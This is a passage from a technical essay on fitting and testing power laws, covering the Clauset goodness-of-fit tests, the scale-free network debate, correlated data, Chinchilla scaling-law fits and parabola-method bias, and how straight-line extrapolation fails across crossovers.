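Some of the 17 passes are weak evidence for a power law. The four data sets with fewer than 100 values above x_min (wars, religions, bird sightings and power cuts) all passed, while the seven that failed each had at least 302. A power law with a cut-off fitted six of the 17 better than a pure one, and Clauset and colleagues rated ten others as only moderately supported because other distributions were also plausible.

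They called the power law truly convincing in one case, the frequencies of words in *Moby Dick*, and wrote that none of the alternatives carried any weight there. Their figures only partly support this. They could rule out the exponential and the stretched exponential for words, but the comparison with the log-normal was inconclusive (p = 0.69). The power law fit clearly better than the log-normal only for the sizes of web requests, where it had already failed the goodness-of-fit test. So none of the 24 data sets both passed that test and ruled out the log-normal.

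The exponential was much easier to exclude. The power law fit clearly better than the exponential in all the data sets except power cuts, religions and email address books. Most of these data sets therefore have heavy tails, though it is unclear which heavy-tailed distribution they follow.

### Why log-normals are so hard to exclude

The log-normal bends very slowly on a log-log plot. Its local exponent rises by 2.3/σ² for each tenfold increase in x. For the log-normal in Clauset and colleagues' simulations, with σ = 2, it rises from 1.6 at x = 15 to 2.2 at x = 150. The local exponent of an exponential grows tenfold over the same range.

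An analyst needs values that span a wide range to notice such a slow bend, but heavy-tailed samples have few values at the far end. If the tail follows a power law with an exponent of 2.5, about 32 of every 1,000 tail values are more than ten times x_min, and about one is more than a hundred times x_min.

In a very large sample from the log-normal above 15, maximum likelihood would return a power law with an exponent of 2.03. The cumulative curves of the two distributions are never more than four percentage points apart. With 100 values, a share of 60% has a standard error of about five percentage points from chance alone, so a gap of four is easy to miss. Further out, the ratio between the two curves becomes enormous:

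| x | Share of values at or above x, log-normal | Same share, fitted power law | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8.1% | 9.4% | 1.2 |
| 1,500 | 0.20% | 0.88% | 4.4 |
| 15,000 | 0.0014% | 0.083% | 59 |

A sample of 100 values would probably contain none above 15,000 under either distribution. But an analyst who used the power law to predict how often values exceed that level would overestimate the frequency by a factor of 59. Clauset and colleagues likewise warn that two fits that are indistinguishable within the data can lead to very different conclusions about rare, large events, such as major earthquakes and meteor impacts.

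The log-normal is also more flexible because it has an extra parameter. If μ is far below zero and σ is large, its local exponent hardly changes over any realistic range, making it almost identical to a power law. A log-normal with no limits on μ and σ can therefore never fit noticeably worse than a power law. This helps explain why it had the higher likelihood in 21 of the 24 data sets, though usually not by a significant margin. The positive scores for words and web requests presumably arose because the fitting program did not search such extreme values of μ and σ.

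Clauset and colleagues advise researchers to also consider whether a known mechanism would produce a power law or a rival distribution. A log-normal, for example, tends to arise when many independent random factors multiply together. For repeated attacks on AI models, this means asking how success rates vary across prompts.

### The claim that scale-free networks are rare

The best-known dispute over these tests concerns networks, which consist of nodes (such as people or web pages) and the links between them. A node's degree is its number of links, and researchers usually call a network scale-free if its degrees follow a power law. Holme (2019), in *Rare and everywhere*, recounts how the idea spread. In 1999 Barabási and Albert reported power-law degrees in three networks and proposed an explanation called preferential attachment, in which new nodes tend to link to nodes that already have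 many links. Within a few years, many papers announced further scale-free networks, typically because a log-log plot looked straight enough. Theorists derived striking results, such as that an epidemic can always reach a large part of the population in an infinite scale-free network with an exponent below 3.

*Scale-free networks are rare* (Broido and Clauset, January 2018) applied the two tests to 927 networks from an online index. About half were biological, and the others were social, technological, informational or transport networks. The published version (Broido and Clauset, 2019) covers 928.

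Many networks have more than one set of degrees. In a directed network, such as web pages that link to one another, one can count incoming links, outgoing links or both. So Broido and Clauset turned each network into one or more simple graphs. They discarded graphs with too few or too many links to be plausibly scale-free, which left 3,662 in the published study. For each graph, they fitted a power law to the upper tail, ran the goodness-of-fit test, and compared the power law with the four rivals in the table above. They then graded the evidence for each network.

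| Category | Requirement | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super-Weak | No rival fits significantly better, for at least half of the graphs | 52% | 46% |
| Weakest | The power law passes the goodness-of-fit test, for at least half of the graphs | 33% | 29% |
| Weak | As Weakest, with at least 50 nodes in the tail | 24% | 19% |
| Strong | As Weak and Super-Weak, with an exponent between 2 and 3 for at least half of the graphs | 11% | 10% |
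| Strongest | As Strong for at least 90% of the graphs, and as Super-Weak for at least 95% | 4% | 4% |
| Not Scale Free | Neither Super-Weak nor Weakest | 43% | 49% |

The categories overlap, so the percentages don't add up to 100. The summary of the 2018 version reports the strongest possible evidence for 4% of networks and the weakest possible for 52%. The 52% refers to the Super-Weak category, not the one called Weakest, and it became 46% in the published version. A network can be Super-Weak even if the power law fits badly, as long as no rival fits clearly better. It can also qualify because it has too few nodes for the test to distinguish the power law from its rivals.

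The log-normal fit significantly better than the power law for 48% of the networks and significantly worse for 12%, with the other 40% undecided. Even the exponential fit better than the power law more often than it fit worse, by 41% to 33%. The results varied by type of network, with 28% of technological networks but no social networks reaching the Strong category.

Broido and Clauset checked whether their choices produced these results. Networks of growing fungi made up 28% of the collection, and all of them were Not Scale Free, which is unsurprising for networks that grow across a surface. Without the fungi, the share in the Strongest category rose only from 4% to 5%, but the Super-Weak share rose from 46% to 65%. When they required only one graph per network to qualify, 18% of networks met the Strongest criteria.

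Most of the drop from the Weak share to the Strong share comes from the required range for the exponent, not from rivals that fit better. In the 2018 version, Broido and Clauset no longer counted it against a power law if adding a cut-off improved the fit, and the Strong share hardly changed, from 10.6% to 11.4%. When they also dropped the requirement that the exponent lie between 2 and 3, the Strong share rose to 23%, almost the same as the Weak share.

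### Power laws that hold only in the tail

Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2018), in *Scale-Free Networks Well Done*, replied that the survey looked for too pure a power law. Real networks grow through a mixture of noisy processes, and even the basic model of preferential attachment does not give an exact power law. In that model, the share of nodes with degree k is proportional to 1/(k(k + 1)(k + 2)). The local exponent is about 2.2 at k = 2, 2.7 at k = 10 and 2.97 at k = 100, and approaches 3 as k grows.

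They define a power law more broadly, as statisticians often do. The share of nodes with a degree above k must have the form

ℓ(k)·k^(−(α−1)),

where ℓ(k) is a slowly varying function. This means that for any fixed factor t, the ratio ℓ(tk)/ℓ(k) approaches 1 as k grows. A constant qualifies, and so does the logarithm of k, which rises by 10% between 1,000 and 2,000 but only by 5% between one million and two million. Below any chosen degree, however large, the distribution may have any shape at all.

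Voitalov and colleagues used three estimators of ξ = 1/(α − 1), which all converge to the true value for any distribution of this kind. They call a set of degrees power-law if all three estimates exceed 1/4, which corresponds to an exponent below 5, and not power-law if any estimate is zero or negative. They admit that the threshold of 1/4 is arbitrary. The Hill estimator, one of the three, is always positive because it averages the logarithms of numbers greater than 1, so only the other two can lead to a classification of "not power-law".

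They applied this to 115 networks with at least 1,000 nodes each. Of the undirected networks, 49% were power-law. For directed networks, the share was 24% if both incoming and outgoing links had to qualify, but 82% if either was enough.

No test on a finite sample can show whether a distribution meets the broad definition, as Voitalov and colleagues acknowledge. In one of their examples, 4,999 out of 5,000 values come from a uniform distribution and the remaining one comes from a power law. This distribution counts as a power law, but samples of far fewer than 5,000 values look uniform. Another example, a power law with an exponent of 2 and an exponential cut-off at 500, does not count, although samples of fewer than about 500 values look like a power law. The log-normal causes the same difficulty. Its true ξ is zero, but the Hill estimate for the log-normal above 15 would be 0.97 if the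 cut-off stayed at 15.

### Effects of finite size

Serafino, Cimini and colleagues (2019), in *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects*, took a method from the physics of phase transitions. A network with N nodes can't have a degree above N − 1, so even if the mechanism behind it produces a power law, the tail must fall away at some point. If that is the only departure, the point should move outward in a regular way as the network grows. They express this as

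P(k, N) = k^(−γ)·f(k·N^d),

where P is the share of nodes with degree at least k, γ is α − 1, d is a negative constant, and f is a function that describes the fall at the end.

Most networks come in only one size, so Serafino and colleagues made smaller versions by picking a quarter, half or three-quarters of the nodes at random. They drew 100 samples of each size and averaged the degree distributions. They then plotted P·k^γ against k·N^d for the full network and the three smaller sizes, and looked for values of γ and d that made the curves coincide. They used how closely the curves coincided as one measure of whether the network is scale-free. They also checked whether d was the same when they measured size by links instead of nodes.

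They collected 185 networks from the two sources that the earlier studies had used, after removing many near-duplicates. By their criteria, 27% were strongly scale-free, 23% weakly and 50% not at all. None of the infrastructure networks were strongly scale-free, while 55% of the networks of words in texts were.

In tests on artificial networks with known answers, the method classified 98% of 1,000 networks grown by preferential attachment as strongly scale-free and the other 2% as weakly scale-free. It also correctly rejected a network with log-normal degrees and σ = 0.8. But as σ grew, more log-normal networks passed, until the method could hardly distinguish them from power laws. The likelihood-ratio test has the same weakness. The sizes also span only a factor of four, which Serafino and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation, so the method gives little direct evidence about how a network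 would look at a hundred times its present size.

### Correlated observations

A third objection, which applies well beyond networks, is that both tests assume the observations are independent, and often they are not. *Testing statistical laws in complex systems* (Gerlach and Altmann, 2019) constructs a sequence of numbers that follows a power law with an exponent of 1.5 in the long run, but in which each number depends on the one before. The goodness-of-fit test rejected the power law almost every time, even though it was true by construction.

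Correlated data can fail the goodness-of-fit test even when they follow a power law, because correlated values carry less information than independent ones. If each value resembles its neighbours, a sample of 100,000 may vary as much as a few hundred independent values. The test compares the sample's distance from the fitted curve, D, with the distances of artificial samples of 100,000 independent values. Those samples lie much closer to the curve, so the real data look like a bad fit. For the same reason, the usual standard error of the exponent is too small.

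To correct for dependence in the data, Gerlach and Altmann estimate how far apart two observations must be in the sequence before they are effectively independent, and divide the sample size by that distance. They then shuffle the data, draw a random subset of the reduced size, and run the ordinary test on it, repeating this many times. In their artificial example, the distance was 407, which reduced 100,000 observations to an effective 245. With this correction, the test wrongly rejected the power law 5% of the time, the rate expected at their threshold.

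They applied this to four real data sets, and the ordinary test rejected the proposed law in all four. One set contained 59,555 earthquakes in southern California. Earthquake magnitude is logarithmic, so a power law in the size of the shaking becomes an exponential in magnitude. After the correction they could no longer reject this law, which casts some doubt on Clauset and colleagues' rejection for a different set of Californian earthquakes. But the estimated distance was 791, which leaves only about 75 effective observations. A test with so few observations has little power to reject a law, so passing it is weak support.

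Gerlach and Altmann's one network, a map of connections between the large sub-networks that make up the Internet, still failed the power-law test after they corrected for correlation. Correlation may explain some of Broido and Clauset's rejections, but Gerlach and Altmann did not show that it explains many of them. For networks, the correction also depends on an assumption about how the links were sampled, because nodes have no natural order.

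### Disagreements over data and over definitions

Much of the dispute is about what "scale-free" should mean. Holme distinguishes between researchers who apply the term to an existing finite network and those who apply it to what that network would become if it grew forever. A bad fit to today's data matters a great deal under the first definition but may not matter under the second. Altmann similarly concludes that long-running controversies over statistical laws come mainly from differences in methods, models and interpretation rather than from new observations.

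Several of the choices above are definitions in this sense, so more data would not settle them. They include whether a power law may have a cut-off, whether its exponent must lie between 2 and 3, and whether all the degree distributions of a directed network must qualify. With the same networks and estimators, changing the last choice raised the share of directed networks that qualified in Voitalov and colleagues' study from 24% to 82%.

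Other disagreements do concern data. Broido and Clauset included networks with only a few hundred nodes, while the two replies required at least 1,000. Serafino and colleagues kept only one or a few networks from each near-identical group, whereas Broido and Clauset had counted about 260 fungal networks and more than a hundred snapshots of the Internet. Whether the degrees in a network are independent enough for the standard tests is also a factual question, but it is hard to answer from a single network. Because the collections and criteria differ so much, it means little that all three studies found a figure of about 50%.

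A forecast depends more on whether the power law holds between the largest measurement and the target than on whether it holds in the infinite limit. Voitalov and colleagues describe a variant of preferential attachment in which well-connected nodes attract new links slightly more strongly than in the standard model. Its degrees do not follow a power law in the limit, but with one choice of settings no departure is noticeable until the network has about 10^17 nodes. With those settings, someone who extrapolated a power law from a million nodes to a billion would make a good forecast, even though the power law fails in the limit.

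## Fitting loss curves that level off

Text is partly unpredictable, so a language model's loss can't fall to zero however large the model becomes. The usual formula for a loss curve is therefore a power law plus a constant,

L = E + A·x^(−α),

where x is model size, data or compute, and E is the floor. This curve bends on a log-log plot, so fitting a straight line to it gives the wrong exponent. Fitting the floor together with the exponent solves this, but the two are hard to separate, and analysts working from the same data have reached quite different values for both.

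### How the floor changes the slope

The slope on a log-log plot is the derivative of ln L with respect to ln x, which equals (x/L)·(dL/dx). For this formula it comes to −αA·x^(−α)/L. Since A·x^(−α) is the loss above the floor, L − E, the local exponent is

α(L − E)/L.

The local exponent equals α only if the floor E is zero. With α = 0.3, E = 1.7 and a loss of 2.5, the local exponent is 0.3 × 0.8/2.5 = 0.096, about a third of the true exponent. The table compares this curve with its tangent line on both sides of that point.

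| Scale relative to the point where L = 2.5 | True loss | Local exponent | Loss on the straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.88 | 0.196 | 3.89 |
| 0.1 | 3.30 | 0.145 | 3.12 |
| 1 | 2.50 | 0.096 | 2.50 |
| 10 | 2.10 | 0.057 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 0.032 | 1.61 |
| 1,000 | 1.80 | 0.017 | 1.29 |

The straight line's exponent is too small, but the line still forecasts too low a loss at large scales because it never levels off. At 100 times the scale, its forecast is already below the floor. Suppose x is compute and a company has promised to pause when its models reach a loss of 1.9, as in the scheme that Pachocki and Kaplan are discussing. The straight line predicts the models will reach that loss with 17 times more compute, but they will need about 100 times more.

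In practice, an analyst would fit the line to all the measurements, not only the last one. If the measurements run from 0.01 to 1 in the table, the average slope is 0.15, half the true exponent.

Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) found an error of about this size in real data in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*. They fitted a power law in model size, with and without a floor, to the losses of six open Pythia models, each trained on 300 billion tokens. Leaving out the floor nearly halved the exponent and made the mean squared error almost ten times larger. They warn that leaving it out can easily understate an exponent by more than a factor of two.

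Plotting L − E instead gives a straight line, but only if the estimate of E is very accurate. In the example above, an analyst who assumed a floor of 1.6 instead of 1.7 would see a local exponent of 0.27 at a loss of 2.5 and 0.20 at a loss of 1.9. With an assumed floor of 1.8, the two values would be 0.34 and 0.60. The error is worst at the largest scales, where the loss is near the floor.

The floor also depends on what the experimenter holds fixed. In the two-variable formula L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, if every model is trained on the same number of tokens D, the loss levels off at E + B/D^β as model size N grows, not at E. A floor estimated from one such series therefore does not apply to models trained on more data.

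An exponential can level off too, so Barkeshli and colleagues compared each power law with the best curve of the form a + b·e^(−cx), which has the same number of parameters. The power law fitted better in almost every case. For their small models of natural language, they report that the power law's average squared error was 9 to 15 times smaller when model size varied and 6 to 53 times smaller when the amount of data varied. This is good evidence against an exponential, but an exponential is a weak alternative over a wide range, as it was for distributions. A curve that levels off more slowly than an exponential could fit about as well as the power law and still give a different forecast.

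### What taking logarithms assumes about noise

Even without a floor, a log-log regression is right only for a certain kind of noise. If the noise is multiplicative, each measurement is off by a random percentage:

y = A·x^(−α)·e^ε.

Taking logarithms gives a straight line plus ε. If ε is normally distributed with the same spread everywhere, ordinary least squares on the logarithms gives the maximum-likelihood fit.

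If the noise is additive, so that y = A·x^(−α) + ε, the error in the logarithm of y is about ε/y, which grows as y shrinks. An error of 0.01 is 1% of a value of 1 but 20% of a value of 0.05. A log-log regression weights the two points equally, so it gives too much influence to the small values, which on a falling curve are the measurements at the largest scales. If instead every measurement has an error of about 5%, least squares on the raw values has the opposite problem, because it gives the largest values most of the influence and the smallest almost none.

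Log-log regression suits a curve that has no floor and whose percentage errors are similar over the whole range. Li and colleagues found that log-log regression is very common in scaling-law papers, and they generally advise against it because logarithms exaggerate errors at small values. They cite Goldstein and colleagues, whose experiments used histograms of a distribution. For a curve, the objection about small values holds only if the noise is closer to additive than to multiplicative.

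Biologists have the same argument about allometry, the study of how parts of an organism scale with its size. Packard (2024), in *Data transformation and model selection in bivariate allometry*, recommends giving up the logarithmic transformation. He would fit several formulas to the raw data, with different assumptions about the noise, and select the best. A study of tree roots, *The Allometry of Coarse Root Biomass*, used a rule from Xiao and colleagues to choose between the two noise models. The rule is to fit the power law under each model and calculate its AICc, a score that falls as the likelihood rises and increases with the number of parameters. If the scores differ by more than 2, the rule selects the model with the lower score. Otherwise neither is clearly better, and Xiao and colleagues suggest averaging the two.

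In fitting loss curves, using log L instead of the loss L changes the weights of the data points only moderately, but subtracting a floor E before taking the logarithm changes them a great deal. An error of 0.01 is 0.5% of a loss of 2 and 0.2% of a loss of 5. After subtracting a floor of 1.7, the same error is 1.25% of what remains at a loss of 2.5 and 10% at a loss of 1.8. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined the scatter in six real sets of training runs and found no strong evidence that it varied with compute. That supports additive noise and counts against regression on log(L − E).

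### The direct fit and its replication

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) studied how to divide a compute budget between a larger model and more data. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and used the results to design a model called Chinchilla. Their formula and fitting methods now go by that name.

Training compute C, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs), is about 6ND. If C is fixed, a slightly larger model must see slightly less data. At the best model size, the gain from size and the loss from data cancel:

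α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β.

Substituting D = C/(6N) shows that the best model size grows as C^a, with

a = β/(α + β).

If a = 0.5, model size and data should grow at the same rate. In 2020, Kaplan and other researchers at OpenAI had estimated a at 0.73. By that estimate, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times as large and use only 1.8 times as much data.

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated a in three ways. The most direct was to fit all five parameters of the formula at once. For each run they took the difference r between the logarithms of the predicted and measured losses. They scored it with the Huber loss, which is r²/2 when |r| is at most a threshold δ and grows linearly beyond that, so that a few bad runs can't dominate the fit. They set δ to 0.001 because higher values fitted the small runs too closely and predicted larger held-out runs badly. An optimiser can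 get stuck in a poor solution, so they started it from a grid of 4,500 points and kept the best result.

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" fitted a parametric loss curve and estimated that optimal model size grows as compute to the power a = 0.46, with an 80% confidence interval from 0.454 to 0.455. The paper's other two methods gave 0.50 and 0.49. The loss curve's fitted exponents, 0.3392 and 0.2849, imply a = 0.4565, which is above the interval.

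Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to repeat the direct fit. Without the original data, they recovered 245 runs from a figure in the original paper, reading each run's loss from the colour of its point, to within about 0.01. They left out five runs with very little data per parameter and unusually high losses. Their fit had a higher floor and a much higher β than the published one, and it described the data far better.

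They identified two causes. One was rounding. The original paper gives β as 0.28, but a comment in its source file has 0.2849. With 100 billion tokens, the rounding raises the data term by 13%. The other was the optimiser. Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the Huber loss over the runs instead of summing it, which made the values so small that the optimiser stopped before reaching the best fit. One of the original paper's lead authors confirmed this.

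The same fault also explains why the published interval was so narrow. Hoffmann and colleagues refitted the formula to 100 random subsets of the data, but each time the optimiser stopped close to where it started, so the estimates hardly varied. Besiroglu and colleagues got an 80% interval about 0.05 wide, roughly 50 times the published width. Since standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, an interval as narrow as the published one would require about 600,000 runs.

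*Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) recovered the data from the figure again with a more precise method and got an interval about 0.045 wide. The narrow interval reappeared when each refit started from the solution for the full data. This common shortcut, called a warm start, should be harmless if the optimiser then runs until it converges, but a poor stopping rule will make the results look much too certain.

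The mistake did not harm the Chinchilla model, because Hoffmann and colleagues trained it on 20 tokens per parameter, in line with their other two methods. At that scale, the published fit recommends about 70 tokens per parameter, and the corrected fit recommends about 20. But for models trained with 10^26 FLOPs or more, Besiroglu and colleagues found that anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter was consistent with the data.

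The corrected fit does not settle the exponents either. The table shows several fits to the Chinchilla runs, with the last two columns calculated from the exponents.

| Fit | Runs | Floor E | α | β | a | Compute needed to halve L − E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | over 400 | 1.69 | 0.339 | 0.285 | 0.46 | 88 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, without the five outliers | 240 | 1.82 | 0.348 | 0.366 | 0.51 | 49 times |
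| Besiroglu and colleagues, all recovered runs | 245 | 1.89 | 0.345 | 0.452 | 0.57 | 35 times |
| Czech and colleagues, runs below 10^21 FLOPs, errors in log L | 217 | 1.89 | 0.352 | 0.443 | 0.56 | 34 times |
| Czech and colleagues, runs below 10^21 FLOPs, errors in L | 217 | 1.91 | 0.351 | 0.459 | 0.57 | 33 times |

With the best division of compute, L − E falls as a power of C with exponent αβ/(α + β), and the last column is calculated from this exponent. Fogelson and colleagues estimated from the original fit that halving the error takes about 90 times the compute. The corrected fit lowers this to 49 times, and restoring the five excluded runs, out of 245, lowers it to 35.

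In these fits, a higher floor goes with a higher β because it leaves less of the measured loss for the data term at large scales, so that term must fall faster. Besiroglu and colleagues give β a standard error of 0.02, yet restoring the five outliers changed β by 0.086. The standard error covers random variation among the runs but not the choice of which runs to include.

Barkeshli and colleagues doubt that a single β is enough. They fitted a separate curve in D for each model size in the Chinchilla data and got exponents mostly between 0.3 and 0.6. The separate curves had about a sixth of the squared error of the joint formula, though they also had many more parameters. A small neural network that predicted L from N and D had about half the formula's error on held-out runs. They recommend the network in place of the formula, but they chose the held-out runs at random from the same range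 as the fitted runs. The test shows that the network is better at filling gaps between measurements, but does not measure how well it extrapolates.

The Chinchilla formula is also much less accurate when extrapolated. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted it to small runs and tested it on runs with up to 1,024 times as much compute. The average Huber loss corresponds to an error of about 0.9% on the small runs and 9% or more on the large ones. Using a different optimiser with ordinary squared errors made little difference, raising the error from 9% to at most 11%.

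### The parabola method

Many developers avoid the five-parameter fit and use another of Hoffmann and colleagues' methods:

1. Choose several compute budgets. For each one, train models of different sizes, adjusting the data so that every run uses the same compute.
2. For each budget, plot the final loss against log N, fit a parabola, and take its lowest point as the best model size.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of the best size against the logarithm of compute. The slope is a.

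The method's last step is a log-log regression, which is reasonable here because the best model size has no floor. Czech and colleagues list DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Microsoft and Amazon among its users. They also show that the method is biased even when the data contain no noise and follow the Chinchilla formula exactly.

The bias arises because the curve in step 2 isn't a parabola. Let w be ln(N/N*), where N* is the true best size. Expanding the Chinchilla formula around w = 0 gives

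L = L* + K·[(α + β)·w²/2 + (β² − α²)·w³/6 + …],

where L* is the lowest loss and K is a positive constant. The cubic term disappears if α = β. Otherwise, the loss rises more steeply on one side of the minimum than on the other, and the best-fitting parabola has its lowest point too far toward the flatter side. For 15 model sizes spread evenly on a log scale from 1/k to k times the best size, the shift in ln N is approximately 0.11·(α − β)·(ln k)².

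Czech and colleagues measured this error in simulations with 15 sizes per budget. With the published Chinchilla exponents, 0.34 and 0.28, the method recommended 5.1% too few tokens when the sizes ranged from a sixteenth to 16 times the optimum. Sampling only from half to twice the optimum reduced the error to 0.3%. When one exponent was three times the other, the error over the wide range was 23%. The shift is the same at every budget, so the method still estimates the exponent a correctly, but the fitted line is too high or too low.

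Unlike the first source of error, poor centring can change the exponent. Researchers don't know the best size in advance, so the sizes they test are rarely centred on it. If the centre is off by the same factor at every budget, again only the level of the line is wrong. But if it is right at the smallest budget and drifts to three times the optimum at the largest, the slope changes too, and the error grows with extrapolation. Testing a narrower range of sizes reduces the bias from a lopsided curve but makes the results more sensitive to poor centring.

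To estimate the cost, Czech and colleagues read loss values from a figure Meta had published for Llama 3, an open model with 405 billion parameters. Their parabola fits gave an exponent for data of 0.537, the same as Meta had reported. At Llama 3's budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs, following the parabolas would mean training on about 60% more tokens than a direct fit implies. If the direct fit is correct, this would waste 6.5% of the compute, which Czech and colleagues value at $1.4 million (90% interval $412,000 to $2.9 million). They assume $2 an hour for an H100 chip at 50% utilisation. If that means half of the chip's usual 16-bit speed, the cost would be nearer $2.8 million, so they may have used its faster 8-bit speed.

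Little of this waste comes from the lopsided curve. The two exponents for Llama 3 are almost equal, and the waste was only 0.2% in a simulation with those exponents and drifting centres. The two methods nearly agreed once Czech and colleagues removed points far from the minimum and budgets where the curve was almost flat. The main problem was therefore the design of the experiment, which a developer could fix without giving up the method.

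The direct fit still has an advantage when the data are noisy. In simulations with equal exponents and perfect centring, where neither method is biased, the parabola method's estimates of the exponent had about eight times the variance of the direct fit's. The parabola method discards information by fitting each budget separately.

Its main attraction is that it avoids a difficult optimisation. In one noise-free example, Czech and colleagues found that the error of the direct fit was about 10^11 times more sensitive to some combinations of parameters than to others. It was least sensitive to combinations made up almost entirely of A and B, so an optimiser can stop with A and B still far from their best values, much as happened in the original Chinchilla fit.

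They recommend a simpler search. For any given α and β, the formula is linear in E, A and B, so ordinary least squares finds their best values. The optimiser then searches over only α and β, and the ratio of sensitivities falls to about 11. They compared the methods on 9,216 noisy data sets, with badly centred sizes and one exponent three times the other. The largest error in a was 34% with this search, 44% with Hoffmann and colleagues' direct fit, and 716% with parabolas. A direct fit from a single random starting point was off by as much as 296%, so the direct method is reliable only with careful optimisation. All these comparisons assume that the Chinchilla formula is correct.

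### Choices that change the answer

Readers often can't check how carefully a published curve was fitted. Of the 51 scaling-law papers that Li and colleagues surveyed, only 28 described how they fitted the curve. Nineteen came with analysis code, and 17 provided the models or their scores. Many papers omitted the number of data points. Among those that gave it, the number ranged from four to several hundred, and most used fewer than 50. Most papers reported no meaningful check of the fitted law.

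Li and colleagues then fitted scaling laws themselves, changing one decision at a time. They used the recovered Chinchilla runs, runs from a 2024 study by Porian and colleagues, and their own models with 12 million to 1 billion parameters. Every type of decision they examined affected the result in at least some of the data, but some types mattered much more than others.

| Decision | Effect on the recommended model size or amount of data |
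|---|---|
| Learning rate (the step size in training): tuned for each model, or the same for all | Dramatic |
| Leaving out models above about 100 million parameters | Major shift |
| Leaving out embedding parameters when counting N | Substantial, and growing with scale |
| Starting points for the optimiser | Large in some data sets |
| Using results from partway through training | Sometimes steadier fits, but not reliably |
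| Squared, absolute or Huber errors | Smaller, but still a wide range |
| Choice of optimiser | Often none, with unpredictable exceptions |
| Using C = 6ND instead of an exact count | None visible |

Embedding parameters are the numbers that represent each token in the vocabulary. They make up a much larger share of a small model than of a large one, so leaving them out of the parameter count changes the slope of the fit as well as its level. This seems to explain much of the disagreement between the OpenAI study of 2020 and Hoffmann and colleagues. Barkeshli and colleagues reproduced both results with the same small two-layer models. When they counted embeddings, the best model size and amount of data grew with compute at nearly the same rate. When they excluded embeddings, the model-size exponent a was 0.74, close to OpenAI's 0.73.

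A faulty fit can also appear to replicate because of where the optimiser starts. Li and colleagues started it from Hoffmann and colleagues' published values and got almost the same values back for the recovered Chinchilla data, although a search over the full grid found a better fit.

The range of the experiments can similarly bias a fit toward the expected answer. Li and colleagues fitted one law using only runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter and another using only runs with at least 22. Above 10^22 FLOPs, the first law recommended fewer than 18 tokens per parameter and the second more than 22. A researcher who tests only ratios near an expected optimum may therefore seem to confirm it. Barkeshli and colleagues found that, in nearly all cases, their fitted parameters were sensitive to the range of data they included. Their confidence intervals do not include this uncertainty.

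## Short ranges and fits that diverge beyond the data

A curve can match every measurement closely and still give a bad forecast. Over one or two factors of ten, almost any smooth curve looks straight on a log-log plot, which means that many formulas can fit a short range of data and diverge only beyond it. Even with a single formula, parameter values that fit the data about equally well can give very different forecasts.

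### Why short ranges look straight

Suppose the local exponent of a falling curve rises steadily by 0.1 for every tenfold increase in x, for example from 0.5 to 1.0 over a factor of 100,000. This curve is not a power law. But a straight line on the log-log plot through the two ends of the measured range is at most 2.9% away from the curve if the range covers a factor of 10, 12% for a factor of 100, and 30% for a factor of 1,000. The gap between the logarithms grows with the square of the range's length on the plot. With 5% noise, an analyst who measured over a factor of 10 would probably not notice the bend, but extending the line by another factor of 1,000 would give a forecast four times too high.

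A common rule of thumb is that a candidate power law should look roughly straight over at least two factors of ten on both axes of a log-log plot. Many published claims fail this test, including nearly all of those about biological networks. The relation between an organism's size and metabolic rate passes easily because it holds over many orders of magnitude, from bacteria to whales.

The rule is hard to apply to AI loss curves because their exponents are small. With the exponent of about 0.154 from the original Chinchilla fit, compute must grow by a factor of about 10^13 to reduce the loss above the floor by a factor of 100. No developer has measured a loss curve over such a range, so the rule would exclude every such curve, including any that forecast well.

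The rule also leaves the analyst free to choose which part of the plot should look straight. In *me and power laws* (2018), a network scientist recalls that researchers used to check for power laws by looking at log-log histograms. They excused bends at small values because only the tail mattered, and bends at large values because real networks are finite. An analyst who can ignore both ends will find a middle part that looks straight enough in most smooth curves.

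### Crossovers between power laws

A more serious limit is that a curve can satisfy the rule and then change beyond the data. Consider the sum of two power laws,

y = x^(−1) + 0.01·x^(−0.2).

At x = 1, the second term makes up 1% of the total. A straight line through the values of y at x = 1 and x = 10 gives an exponent of 0.978. Between those points, the line and the curve differ by at most 1.1%.

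| x | True value | Local exponent | Straight-line forecast | True value ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.106 | 0.95 | 0.106 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.0140 | 0.77 | 0.0112 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.00351 | 0.43 | 0.00118 | 3.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.00168 | 0.25 | 0.000124 | 14 |
| 100,000 | 0.00101 | 0.21 | 0.000013 | 77 |

The two terms are equal at x ≈ 316. At x = 100,000, the second term makes up 99% of the total and the forecast is 77 times too low.

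Measuring over a longer range doesn't help if the measurements lie further from the crossover. If the analyst measured from x = 0.01 to x = 1, both axes would cover two factors of ten and the line would match the curve to within half a percent, but the forecast for x = 100,000 would be too low by a factor of 98.

Every sum of decaying power laws with positive coefficients behaves this way. Write it as y = Σ A_i·x^(−α_i). Its local exponent is

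Σ w_i·α_i,

where w_i is the share of y that comes from term i. As x grows, the terms with large exponents shrink fastest, so the weight moves to the terms with small ones. The derivative of the local exponent with respect to ln x is minus the weighted variance of the α_i, which is never positive. The local exponent therefore keeps falling toward the smallest α_i, and the slowest-falling term wins in the end, however small its coefficient.

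The curve therefore always bends upward on a log-log plot, and a line through any two of its points lies below it at every point further out. If y is an error or a failure rate, the straight-line forecast is too optimistic. A floor is the special case where the slowest-decaying term has an exponent of zero.

Sums like this are likely whenever several sources of error shrink at different rates, as the model-size and data terms do in the Chinchilla formula. Other curves, such as a power law with an exponential cut-off, bend downward instead, so a straight-line forecast is too high.

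### Broken scaling laws

Some researchers fit curves made of several power laws joined end to end. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, took a formula of this kind from astrophysics:

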